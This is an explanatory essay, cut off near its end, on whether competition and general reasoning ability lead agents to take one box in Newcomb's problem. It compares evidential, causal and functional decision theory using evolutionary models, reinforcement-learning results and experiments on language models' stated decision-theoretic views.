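# Does intelligence lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem?

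## Newcomb's problem and the hypothesis to be tested

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that the contents are settled before it chooses.

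One hypothesis is that competition selects for general reasoning ability, which in turn leads agents to take one box. This matters beyond Newcomb's problem because in many other decisions, too, an agent's choice is evidence about something valuable that the choice does not cause. Such decisions are called Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the term for cases where an agent's decision carries information about what similar agents, including copies of it, will do.

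Whether one-boxing is rational is a separate question from whether intelligent agents come to endorse it. A philosopher may think one-boxing is a mistake and still expect intelligent agents to do it, or be convinced that one-boxing is right and doubt that intelligence has much to do with whether agents choose it.

### Two arguments and a long disagreement

The agent's winnings depend on its choice and on what the predictor has already done:

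| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two standard arguments in 1974 as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, printed as Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The expected-utility argument starts from the predictor's record. Since the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, taking both boxes will almost certainly yield $1,000, and taking one will almost certainly yield $1,000,000. The dominance argument starts from the boxes, which either contain the million or don't. If they do, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 for one-boxing, and if they don't, it yields $1,000 against nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so decision theorists call it dominant.

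A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the appeal of dominance reasoning with a story. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows her advice in advance and, it seems, should follow it even if no such friend exists. One-boxers tend to reply that the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who follow such advice, which leads to a separate dispute about who ends up richer and whether that matters.

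Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students before he published. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes his 1969 report that almost everyone found the answer perfectly clear, yet they divided almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". His report was informal and gave no counts. Of the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four argued that the predictor could not exist. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are an unusual group, and nobody measured how well they reasoned. Newcomb was a one-boxer, according to Slate. Specialists still disagree, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) notes that 57 years of debate have produced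 no consensus.

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on all the facts and calculations in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what to choose. Many letter-writers thought the two-boxer hopes to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that the two-boxer fully expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. In many disputes, a better reasoner can correct one side's mistake about a fact or calculation. If greater reasoning ability moves agents toward one answer to Newcomb's problem, it must do so in some other way.

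### The two classical rules and their arithmetic

Each argument applies a general rule. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Both rules evaluate an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by a probability and adding up the results, but they use different probabilities.

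For EDT, let S₁, …, Sₙ be states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. The value of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) · u(A, Sₙ),

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. CDT has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys. In David Lewis's version of 1981, each of the states K₁, …, Kₙ specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent now does:

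U(A) = P(K₁) · u(A, K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) · u(A, Kₙ).

The probabilities no longer depend on the act. In Newcomb's problem the relevant states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", because the agent's choice affects neither.

Suppose now that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that the agent's utility is proportional to money. EDT gives

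V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent does not need to decide how likely the box is to contain the million. The predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

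Under EDT accuracy does matter, though surprisingly little of it is needed. Write p for the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one-boxing when

p × $1,000,000 > p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so one who beats the coin by a twentieth of a percentage point is already good enough. In general the cut-off is (1 + r)/2, where r is the visible sum divided by the hidden one. With $500,000 in the transparent box it would rise to 75%.

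| Predictor's accuracy | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes | CDT: advantage of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

The cut-off is low enough that the problem may be more than science fiction. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* argues that predictions just accurate enough for EDT to favour one box are feasible without any fantastic elements. Many of Gardner's correspondents had arrived at .5005 by the same calculation and thought it resolved the puzzle. Nozick pointed out that the figure assumes utility is proportional to money, and that a different utility curve would change it. One correspondent, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently.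 Nozick was not persuaded, because two people can make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, where a difference in their utilities ought to show, and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

Nozick's own worry about EDT came from a different sort of case. A man knows that his father is one of two men, only one of whom carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties. Whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward the scholarly life, which the other man lacked. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. But choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so EDT appears to recommend baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's parentage does not depend on his career. CDT avoids this result. But Nozick was careful about how much the case could prove. He wrote that anyone who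 offers a clear case as a guide to an unclear one must also explain why the unclear one is less clear, and that the explanation must not give a reason to decide the two differently.

On the standard reading, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two, but there are exceptions on both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellery Eells holds that EDT recommends two-boxing once the agent reflects on its own evidence. If the agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of its choice and the prediction, and the agent already knows them, then its choice adds no information about what is in the box. The probability of the million is then the same conditional on either choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* contends that only an accurate simulation of the participant's thoughts could yield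 near-perfect prediction, and that in this case CDT recommends one box, because a participant who might be the simulation has a chance of causing the million to go into the box. A count of one-boxers is therefore only a rough guide to how many agents follow EDT.

### Functional decision theory and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rule, directs an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a way to avoid counterexamples to both EDT and CDT, and bases it on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two systems are related in this way when they compute the same mathematical function, so they must return the same result on the same input, even when we reason about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if two calculators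 multiply the same pair of numbers, neither causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to suppose that one had correctly shown a different product while the other's answer stayed the same.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by modelling how the agent decides. The model's output therefore matches the agent's decision, so the million is there if the agent takes one box and missing if the agent takes both. Under FDT, the agent should take one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate because its model reproduces the agent's decision 99 times in 100, the expected payoffs are the same as under EDT. The two theories give different answers in Nozick's story of the uncertain father. A gene does not compute the son's decision, so under FDT its presence is a fixed fact and he is free to become an academic. Similarly, if the predictor relied on the agent's birthplace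 and did not model its reasoning, under FDT the agent should take both boxes.

The prisoner's dilemma applies the same structure to interactions between agents. Two isolated suspects each choose whether to confess or stay silent. With the figures used in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a suspect who confesses serves five years if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. A suspect who stays silent serves eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner is also silent. Confessing therefore gives a shorter sentence whatever the partner does. Suppose, though, that the suspect is 80% confident that the partner, being much like her, will choose as she does. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence. With these figures, it does so whenever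 her confidence that they will choose alike exceeds two thirds.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player plays once against a copy of themselves. Cooperating (staying silent) corresponds to one-boxing and defecting (confessing) to two-boxing. EDT and FDT recommend silence, because the comparison is between one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. CDT still recommends confessing, because the player's choice does not influence the copy's. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, recognised in the 1970s that such a dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player.

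### The hypothesis as two links

The hypothesis has two steps, and either could be false even if the other is true. The first is that when agents compete, whether for food, customers or continued use, those with greater general reasoning ability tend to win, so the ability becomes more common or more pronounced. The second is that greater general reasoning ability makes an agent more likely to one-box.

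General reasoning ability has to mean skill at drawing correct conclusions across many subjects, measured without scoring people on which decision theory they favour. If a test counted two-boxing as an error, one-boxers would score higher by construction, and the second link could not fail. Epoch AI describes a benchmark, DTBench, that separates ability from attitude. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research built it, and it contains 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. A capability question has a correct answer, such as what CDT implies in a given case. An attitude question asks what one should do, which the theories disagree about. The second link predicts that ability, as measured by capability questions or general tests of reasoning, correlates with a particular set of answers to attitude questions.

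Nobody appears to have published the whole chain as a single claim. It is assembled from separate work done for other purposes. For the first link, *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* reports an artificial neural network model in which selection for efficient decisions in cooperative dilemmas can create selection for greater cognitive ability. Orbell, Morikawa and Allen ran an evolutionary simulation to study "political intelligence", by which they mean the capacity to manipulate what others can learn about one's future behaviour and to see through such manipulation. A simulation can show that such a selection pressure is possible, but not how common it is. Both works also concern social life, and skill at reading other minds is much narrower than skill at reasoning in general.

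Support for the second link comes mostly from writing on large language models. The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* tested nine models, and all of them endorsed one-boxing. It was written by a self-described apologist for FDT, who is tempted to conclude that AI converges on one-boxing because it is "the smart position", though he adds several caveats. Another post, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, cites a 2024 paper in which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher general capability scores were more likely to one-box. This finding is closer to what the second link requires because it compares stronger models with weaker ones, but it is only a correlation and doesn't address how competition shaped the models.

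Even if stronger competition goes with better reasoning, and better reasoning with one-boxing, competition may not lead to one-boxing. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of competition correlates with reasoning ability at 0.5, and reasoning ability with one-boxing at 0.5. If competition affects one-boxing only through ability, the correlation between competition and one-boxing is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is rather weak. If competition also affects one-boxing by other routes, the correlation could be anything from −0.5 to 1. For example, a contest might sharpen its participants' reasoning while teaching them to defect. This is plausible, since *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Kimi K2.6, a language model, moved toward causal decision theory in twin prisoner's dilemmas after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

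### Conduct, disposition and endorsement

"Leads to one-boxing" could mean that the agent takes one box, that it has a standing disposition to do so whenever the problem arises, or that on reflection it judges one-boxing to be the right choice.

The difference between one-boxing and judging it rational is clearest for followers of CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself is irrational. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Tuesday and present the boxes on Wednesday. Its choices on Monday can still affect the prediction, so CDT gives it a reason to become an agent that one-boxes. If it succeeds, it will take one box on Wednesday while still believing that taking both would be better. An observer who recorded only its choice would wrongly conclude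 that it had come to consider one-boxing rational.

Taking both boxes can also give a misleading impression of a person's reasoning. Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner's column that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He wanted to defy the predictor, whom he identified with God, and assert his free will, even though doing so would probably cost him a million dollars. This reason has little to do with causal expected utility. Other correspondents said that if the predictor had not yet read them, they would try hard to settle on one box and hope to change their minds at the last moment. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

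For the second link, endorsement is the version that matters most, because that link is supposed to operate through the agent's reasoning. The first link depends on behaviour, because competition rewards what agents do and would neither favour nor penalise an opinion about decision theory that never affected their actions. Evidence for the chain therefore has to connect endorsement to behaviour, and evidence of what an agent says is not enough on its own. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* notes this limitation in its own results, saying that a model's testimony may not predict what the model would do.

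The first link in the hypothesis fails if competition rewards narrow skills or resources over general reasoning. The second fails if agents who reason better, by an independent measure, are no more inclined to endorse one-boxing than agents who reason worse.

### Four rival hypotheses

Several other accounts compete with the chain. More than one of them could be true, and some could be true of people but not of machines.

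- Direct selection: competition favours one-boxing because one-boxing itself pays, whatever the agent's general ability, an idea close to the one that Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explores by placing FDT agents under evolutionary pressure.
- Independence: reasoning ability and decision theory vary separately, much as ability and ultimate goals might, so that two equally brilliant agents could disagree about the boxes for ever.
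- Copying: agents one-box because the texts they learned from or the communities they belong to favour it, which *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* considers as an explanation of its own findings.
- Drift toward two-boxing: better or better-trained reasoners move away from one-boxing, as one might suspect from *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, where philosophy undergraduates divide about evenly while professional philosophers lean to two boxes.

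*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, a laboratory experiment whose title states its main finding, gives some further support to the suspicion of a drift. But its subjects played against other people, not copies of themselves, so a subject who defected could still cooperate with a copy.

Direct selection is probably the hardest of the four to separate from the chain. Where rivals and partners can read one another's intentions, as in the simulation by Orbell and colleagues, selection may favor both skill at reading others and behavior that others can safely predict. Reasoning ability and one-boxing could then rise together in a population without either causing the other.

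## Checking whether competition rewards one-boxing

Competition can spread a way of choosing through biological descent, the growth of successful firms, or training that makes an AI model more likely to repeat whatever it did before receiving a high reward. One-boxing spreads if one-boxers do better than two-boxers by whatever measure the process uses, whether or not one-boxing is rational. In Newcomb-like problems, whether one-boxers do better depends heavily on what the predictor observes.

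### When predictors can see how someone decides

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, put Newcomb's problem into an evolving population, and Albert and Heiner published a journal version in 2003. Their model has four steps:

1. Players come from two populations, predictors and "predictees", and meet in random pairs.
2. The predictor observes the predictee's type, which allows it to predict the choice.
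3. The predictee calculates expected utilities by the principle that defines its type. Predictees of one type use the Backtracking Principle, which takes their own predictability into account, and they take one box. Those of the other type use the Disconnection Principle, which ignores it, and they take both.
4. The payoffs determine which type becomes more common. Given predictability, evolution favours the backtrackers.

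The approach is "indirect" because evolution affects agents' choices only by acting on how they evaluate their options. This makes the model unusually relevant to endorsement, because the trait that spreads is a way of calculating. But a predictee that took one box out of habit, without calculating anything, would win just as much if predictors could see the habit.

The model doesn't require the choice to influence the past, because the predictee's type exists before the meeting and affects both the prediction and the choice. Albert and Heiner include a causal analysis to show that their result does not rest on unusual causal assumptions. A convinced two-boxer can therefore accept the result and still deny that one-boxing is rational, a dispute covered in the next section.

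The predictors need not be very good. Suppose they are right 60% of the time about both types, which is well above the break-even accuracy of 50.05%. The average winnings are

one-boxers: 0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $600,000

two-boxers: 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000.

If each type reproduces in proportion to its winnings, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. One-boxers who started as 1% of the population would be in the majority after 12 generations.

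This calculation assumes that life consists entirely of Newcomb's problem. Most of the time, an agent can do well by imagining each available act, holding everything else fixed and choosing the act with the best result, much as CDT recommends. A disposition to one-box might be costly in these ordinary situations. For instance, an agent might overgeneralise it and start giving up good things merely because they are correlated with bad ones, like the son who avoids an academic career for fear of having his father's gene. Suppose that 1% of encounters are Newcomb's problem with a 60% accurate predictor, and that the disposition costs c dollars in each of the others. It spreads only if

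0.01 × $199,000 > 0.99 × c,

so c must be less than about $2,010. If only one encounter in 10,000 is of this kind, the limit falls to about $20. Whether evolution favours one-boxing in a real population therefore depends on how often its members face such predictors and how much is at stake when they do. Albert and Heiner's result takes predictability as given, so it cannot settle either question.

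### When predictors read a marker

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticise indirect-evolution models for artificially restricting the strategies agents can use. The criticism matters here because Albert and Heiner allow only two types of predictee, and a predictor who sees the type can tell what the predictee will choose. A less restricted population might include agents that look like one type but choose like the other.

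Suppose every one-boxer carries an inherited marker, such as a blue spot, and predictors fill the opaque box for anyone who has it. A marked one-boxer earns $1,000,000. If a mutation produces an agent that has the spot but takes both boxes, that agent earns $1,001,000, so its descendants gradually replace the one-boxers. Less reliable detection would not help the one-boxers. If predictors detect the spot only 60% of the time, a marked one-boxer averages $600,000 and a marked two-boxer averages $601,000. As in the dominance argument, the two-boxer is always $1,000 ahead because the prediction is the same for both.

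With perfect detection, spotted two-boxers have an advantage of only 0.1% per generation, so they spread slowly. If they start as one in a thousand of the spotted population, they need about 6,900 generations to reach half. But as they spread, the spot becomes a less reliable sign of what an agent will do. Predictors who suffer from their mistakes may then stop filling boxes for spotted agents, which would leave two-boxers with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Or they may look for another sign that is harder to separate from the decision.

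Predicting from the marker does not necessarily select against FDT. FDT recommends taking both boxes when the prediction depends on the marker rather than the agent's reasoning, just as it does when the predictor goes by birthplace. An FDT agent with the marker would therefore earn the same $1,001,000 as the mutant. If the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning, the agent would take one box, so evolution in a world with both kinds of predictor might favour agents that can tell which kind they face.

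### Dispositions that other people can read

Human character may be a more reliable signal than a spot that anyone can carry, but a less reliable one than a decision rule that everyone can see. The economist Robert Frank, in a 1987 paper that Albert and Heiner cite, asked whether a self-interested agent who could choose his own preferences would want a conscience. One reason to want one is that other people may notice it and trust him. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that people disposed to keep agreements can do better than people who break them whenever they would gain by it, if others can tell the two groups apart well enough.

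A simple example shows how accurate predictions must be for honesty to be rewarded. A shopkeeper wants to hire an assistant for one day and will leave the assistant alone with the till. An honest assistant earns $100, a dishonest one takes home $150 and is never caught, and an applicant whom the shopkeeper distrusts gets nothing. If the shopkeeper judges applicants correctly with probability p, honest applicants average $100 × p and dishonest ones average $150 × (1 − p). Honest applicants therefore earn more on average when p is above 60%. At 75%, they average $75 and dishonest applicants average $37.50. At 55%, they average $55 and dishonest applicants average $67.50. The required accuracy is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because stealing increases the assistant's earnings by 50%, whereas the visible $1,000 adds only 0.1% to the million.

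Unlike someone facing Newcomb's opaque box, the assistant already knows that the prediction was favourable, because the shopkeeper hired them. Stealing would therefore not be evidence that they had been turned away, so EDT, like CDT, recommends theft to an assistant who cares only about money. FDT recommends honesty if the shopkeeper judged applicants by working out how they would decide. Competition for trust may thus favour conduct that EDT would not recommend once the assistant has been hired. It also gives people an incentive to fake an honest manner, which becomes another blue spot if dishonest people learn to fake it well.

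### When similar agents meet

Cooperation can spread without any prediction if cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that the correct framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, which set out what became the standard version of EDT.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, gives the mathematics. Suppose that individuals pair up to play a game whose payoffs are measured in offspring. Let F(B, A) be the fitness of strategy B when it meets strategy A. If pairs form at random, the expected fitness of B is

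P(A₁) · F(B, A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) · F(B, Aₙ),

where P(A) is the share of the population that plays A. If pairing is not random, the shares must be conditional on the strategy whose fitness one is calculating:

P(A₁ | B) · F(B, A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | B) · F(B, Aₙ).

This has the same form as EDT's formula for the value of an act. For cooperation it leads to a simple condition. Suppose that cooperating costs an individual c and gives its partner b. Cooperators and defectors both receive b when their partner cooperates, but only cooperators pay c. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected fitness when

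[P(cooperator | cooperator) − P(cooperator | defector)] × b > c.

Each term in the bracket is the chance of meeting a cooperator, given one's own strategy. Skyrms calls the difference between them R. The condition is then R × b > c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton.

Skyrms takes an example from Hamilton in which two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Here b is 2 and c is 1, so cooperation spreads only if R is greater than 1/2. Strangers paired at random have an R of 0, so defection spreads. Siblings have an R of exactly 1/2 when cooperation is rare and comes from a dominant gene. A cooperator then averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, the same as a defector. Clones have an R of 1, so cooperators get 3 while defectors get 2.

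Correlation can also come from sources other than kinship. Hamilton mentioned that altruists might recognise one another, or that a gene for altruism might also affect where its carriers settle. In each case the probabilities are frequencies in the population, and no organism needs to have beliefs about them. Cloned microbes could evolve to cooperate without any beliefs about decision theory, so evidence that evolution favours the behaviour EDT recommends is not by itself evidence that it produces agents who endorse EDT.

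### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, selection acts within the life of a single agent, which tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent learns to one-box if it does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. Against a predictor that is usually right about each choice, its average winnings will have been much higher after one-boxing.

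The result changes if the predictor knows the agent's policy (the probability that it takes each action) but cannot foresee which action the agent will take. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for value-based learners, which estimate the average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

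In their version of Newcomb's problem, the policy one-boxes with probability p, and the opaque box contains 10 units of reward with the same probability. Two-boxing always adds 5 units. On average, one-boxing yields 10p and two-boxing yields 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole yields p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average for the whole policy |
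|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time earns an average of 14 when it two-boxes and 9 when it one-boxes, so it two-boxes more. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, which lowers both averages but leaves two-boxing 5 units ahead. This continues until the learner always two-boxes and earns 5, although it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

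Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about this behaviour. It applies to value-based learners that keep exploring every action, form accurate estimates in the limit and increasingly choose the action they rate highest. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a "ratifiable" policy, one that uses only actions that are best given that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb's problem. The theorem doesn't cover learners that explore too little. A learner that never tries two-boxing will not discover the extra 5 units, so it may keep one-boxing.

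The kind of predictor therefore matters. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. These versions are ordinary learning problems, and Oesterheld's reasoning applies to them. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can predict the probabilities of its actions.

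They also give the example of a trial in which an autonomous car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is. The trial may well favour careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road and people learn that they rarely take risks, some drivers will start cutting them off. The trial measured careful actions under a mixed policy, so it gives little evidence about how a policy of always driving carefully would fare.

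Experiments with simple learners are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a robot version of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. It concludes that what gets rewarded, and how, is among the most important influences on the agent's decision. A learner could also avoid the trap in the table by comparing whole policies, since the last column favours one-boxing. Bell and colleagues point out that Albert and Heiner's model does this, because its types compete as wholes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Bell and colleagues' theorem, arguing for decision procedures that evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like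 problems.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

A 2026 experiment tested whether this kind of pressure can also change a language model's views on decision theory. The experimenters trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot game against another instance of the same model. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must either hold its price or cut it. Each stall gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Some prompts raised the 2-point payoff to 10. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem anyway.

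With the 2-point temptation, the payoffs are those in Hamilton's example minus 2, so cooperation again needs an R above 1/2. The grading removed the advantage identical copies would seem to have in meeting this threshold. At each training step, the experimenters sampled 16 attempts at a prompt and graded each by its average score against the other 15. They then reinforced each attempt according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

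Suppose that 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors. Their grades are

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15.

The group's average is 1/2, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely, even though all 16 would each score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. Starting with more cooperators doesn't help. With 15 cooperators and one defector, the defector scores 2 and each cooperator scores 13/15. The gap is 17/15 in both cases, because an attempt never plays against itself and so meets slightly fewer attempts that made the same choice. In Skyrms's terms, R is −1/15, which is slightly worse for cooperation than random pairing.

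Training converged after 70 steps, and the experimenters published the model's reasoning on the market-stall prompt at several of them. At the first step, Kimi considered the dominance argument for slashing the price but decided that its copy would reach the same conclusion as it did, and held the price. At the last step, it noted that the other stall ran the same model, inferred that both would follow the dominant strategy, and slashed the price.

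Training also shifted Kimi's stated views toward CDT. When asked in 1,000 samples which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, and another 7 involved a predictor, so the change reached problems much closer to Newcomb's. In 18 of 20 attempts after training, Kimi agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from 0 of 20 before.

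The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and chose its features to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on such close imitations of the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general training with several agents might push toward CDT much more weakly, but models could receive far more of that training. The experimenters have no good estimate of the effect in commercial models, and they acknowledge that developers might easily override it by training for the decision theory they want.

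The training may also have favoured defection rather than CDT itself. One reader who generally prefers FDT objected that FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting too. The grading makes this plausible. Reinforcement depends on how far an attempt's score is from the group's average, and these distances add up to zero, so no attempt is reinforced if all of them cooperate or all of them defect. An agent that cares about reinforcement and not about the points in the story gains nothing from universal cooperation, so FDT loses its usual reason to cooperate. The reader still found the move toward CDT unsurprising, because CDT offers a more straightforward argument for defecting and the model may associate the two.

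EDT does not always recommend cooperation between copies either. As the experimenters explain, its recommendation depends on how much evidence the model's choice provides about the copy's choice. If Kimi knew that it cooperated in exactly 70% of cases, its choice would provide no new evidence about the copy's, and EDT would recommend defecting. If Kimi knew that it either always cooperated or always defected, but not which, its choice would reveal the copy's, and EDT would recommend cooperating. In an intermediate case, Kimi considers every probability of cooperating equally likely. The copy then cooperates with probability 2/3 if Kimi cooperates and 1/3 if Kimi defects. The difference of 1/3 is below the required 1/2, so EDT recommends defecting with the 2-point temptation.

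The way the grader assigned credit also matters. According to Oesterheld (2019), the choices of an agent that maximises an overseer's scores depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. His analysis assumes that the agent has already formed its beliefs and leaves out learning, but the way a grader compares options can matter in training too. The grader in the Kimi experiment scored each attempt while holding the other 15 fixed, which is how CDT compares options. Customers might instead compare whole models. A firm choosing between a model whose copies all cooperate and one whose copies all defect would see 1 point per copy from the first and none from the second. Competition between models could therefore reward cooperation even while each model's training discourages it.

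### Conditions that favour each choice

Selection favours one-boxing when competitors differ in what the prediction tracks. This holds for Albert and Heiner's types, for whole policies that a predictor can read, and for individual choices that a predictor foresees with better than break-even accuracy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding condition is that cooperators meet one another often enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. The gains must also outweigh any losses the disposition causes in ordinary encounters.

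Selection favours two-boxing when the competitors share whatever the prediction tracks and differ only in what they do afterwards. Marked one-boxers and marked two-boxers face equally full boxes, so the two-boxers earn $1,000 more. The same is true of a learner's two actions when the predictor has read its policy. Kimi's attempts were similar, since each faced nearly the same set of opponents whether it cooperated or defected.

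None of these models selects for general reasoning ability. Albert and Heiner's types differ in whether they take their predictability into account, not in how well they reason. Bell and colleagues' learners all estimate rewards in the same way, and Kimi's grade depended on its final choice, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Where these processes favour one-boxing, they select for it directly, which could make it common in a population without making anyone in it a better reasoner.

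## Weighing the argument that one-boxers end up richer

Selection can spread one-boxing when one-boxing pays, whether or not it takes any intelligence. Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the same payoffs. If intelligence is skill at getting what one wants, and one-boxers reliably get more, then intelligence seems to require one-boxing. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one-boxers put to two-boxers who think themselves smart. They usually argue about rationality rather than intelligence. Applied to intelligence, the argument has three premises:

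1. Intelligence is skill at getting what one wants.
2. In Newcomb's problem everyone wants money, and one-boxers foreseeably end up with more of it.
3. One-boxers end up with more because they choose better, and not because they had a head start.

If all three premises are true, an intelligent agent takes one box. Hardly anyone disputes the second, and most of the literature concerns the third.

### Judging a procedure by whether it wins

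Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives his version of the argument in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*: "Rational agents should WIN." He would first work out which kinds of agents leave with the most money, and only then decide which choices to call reasonable.

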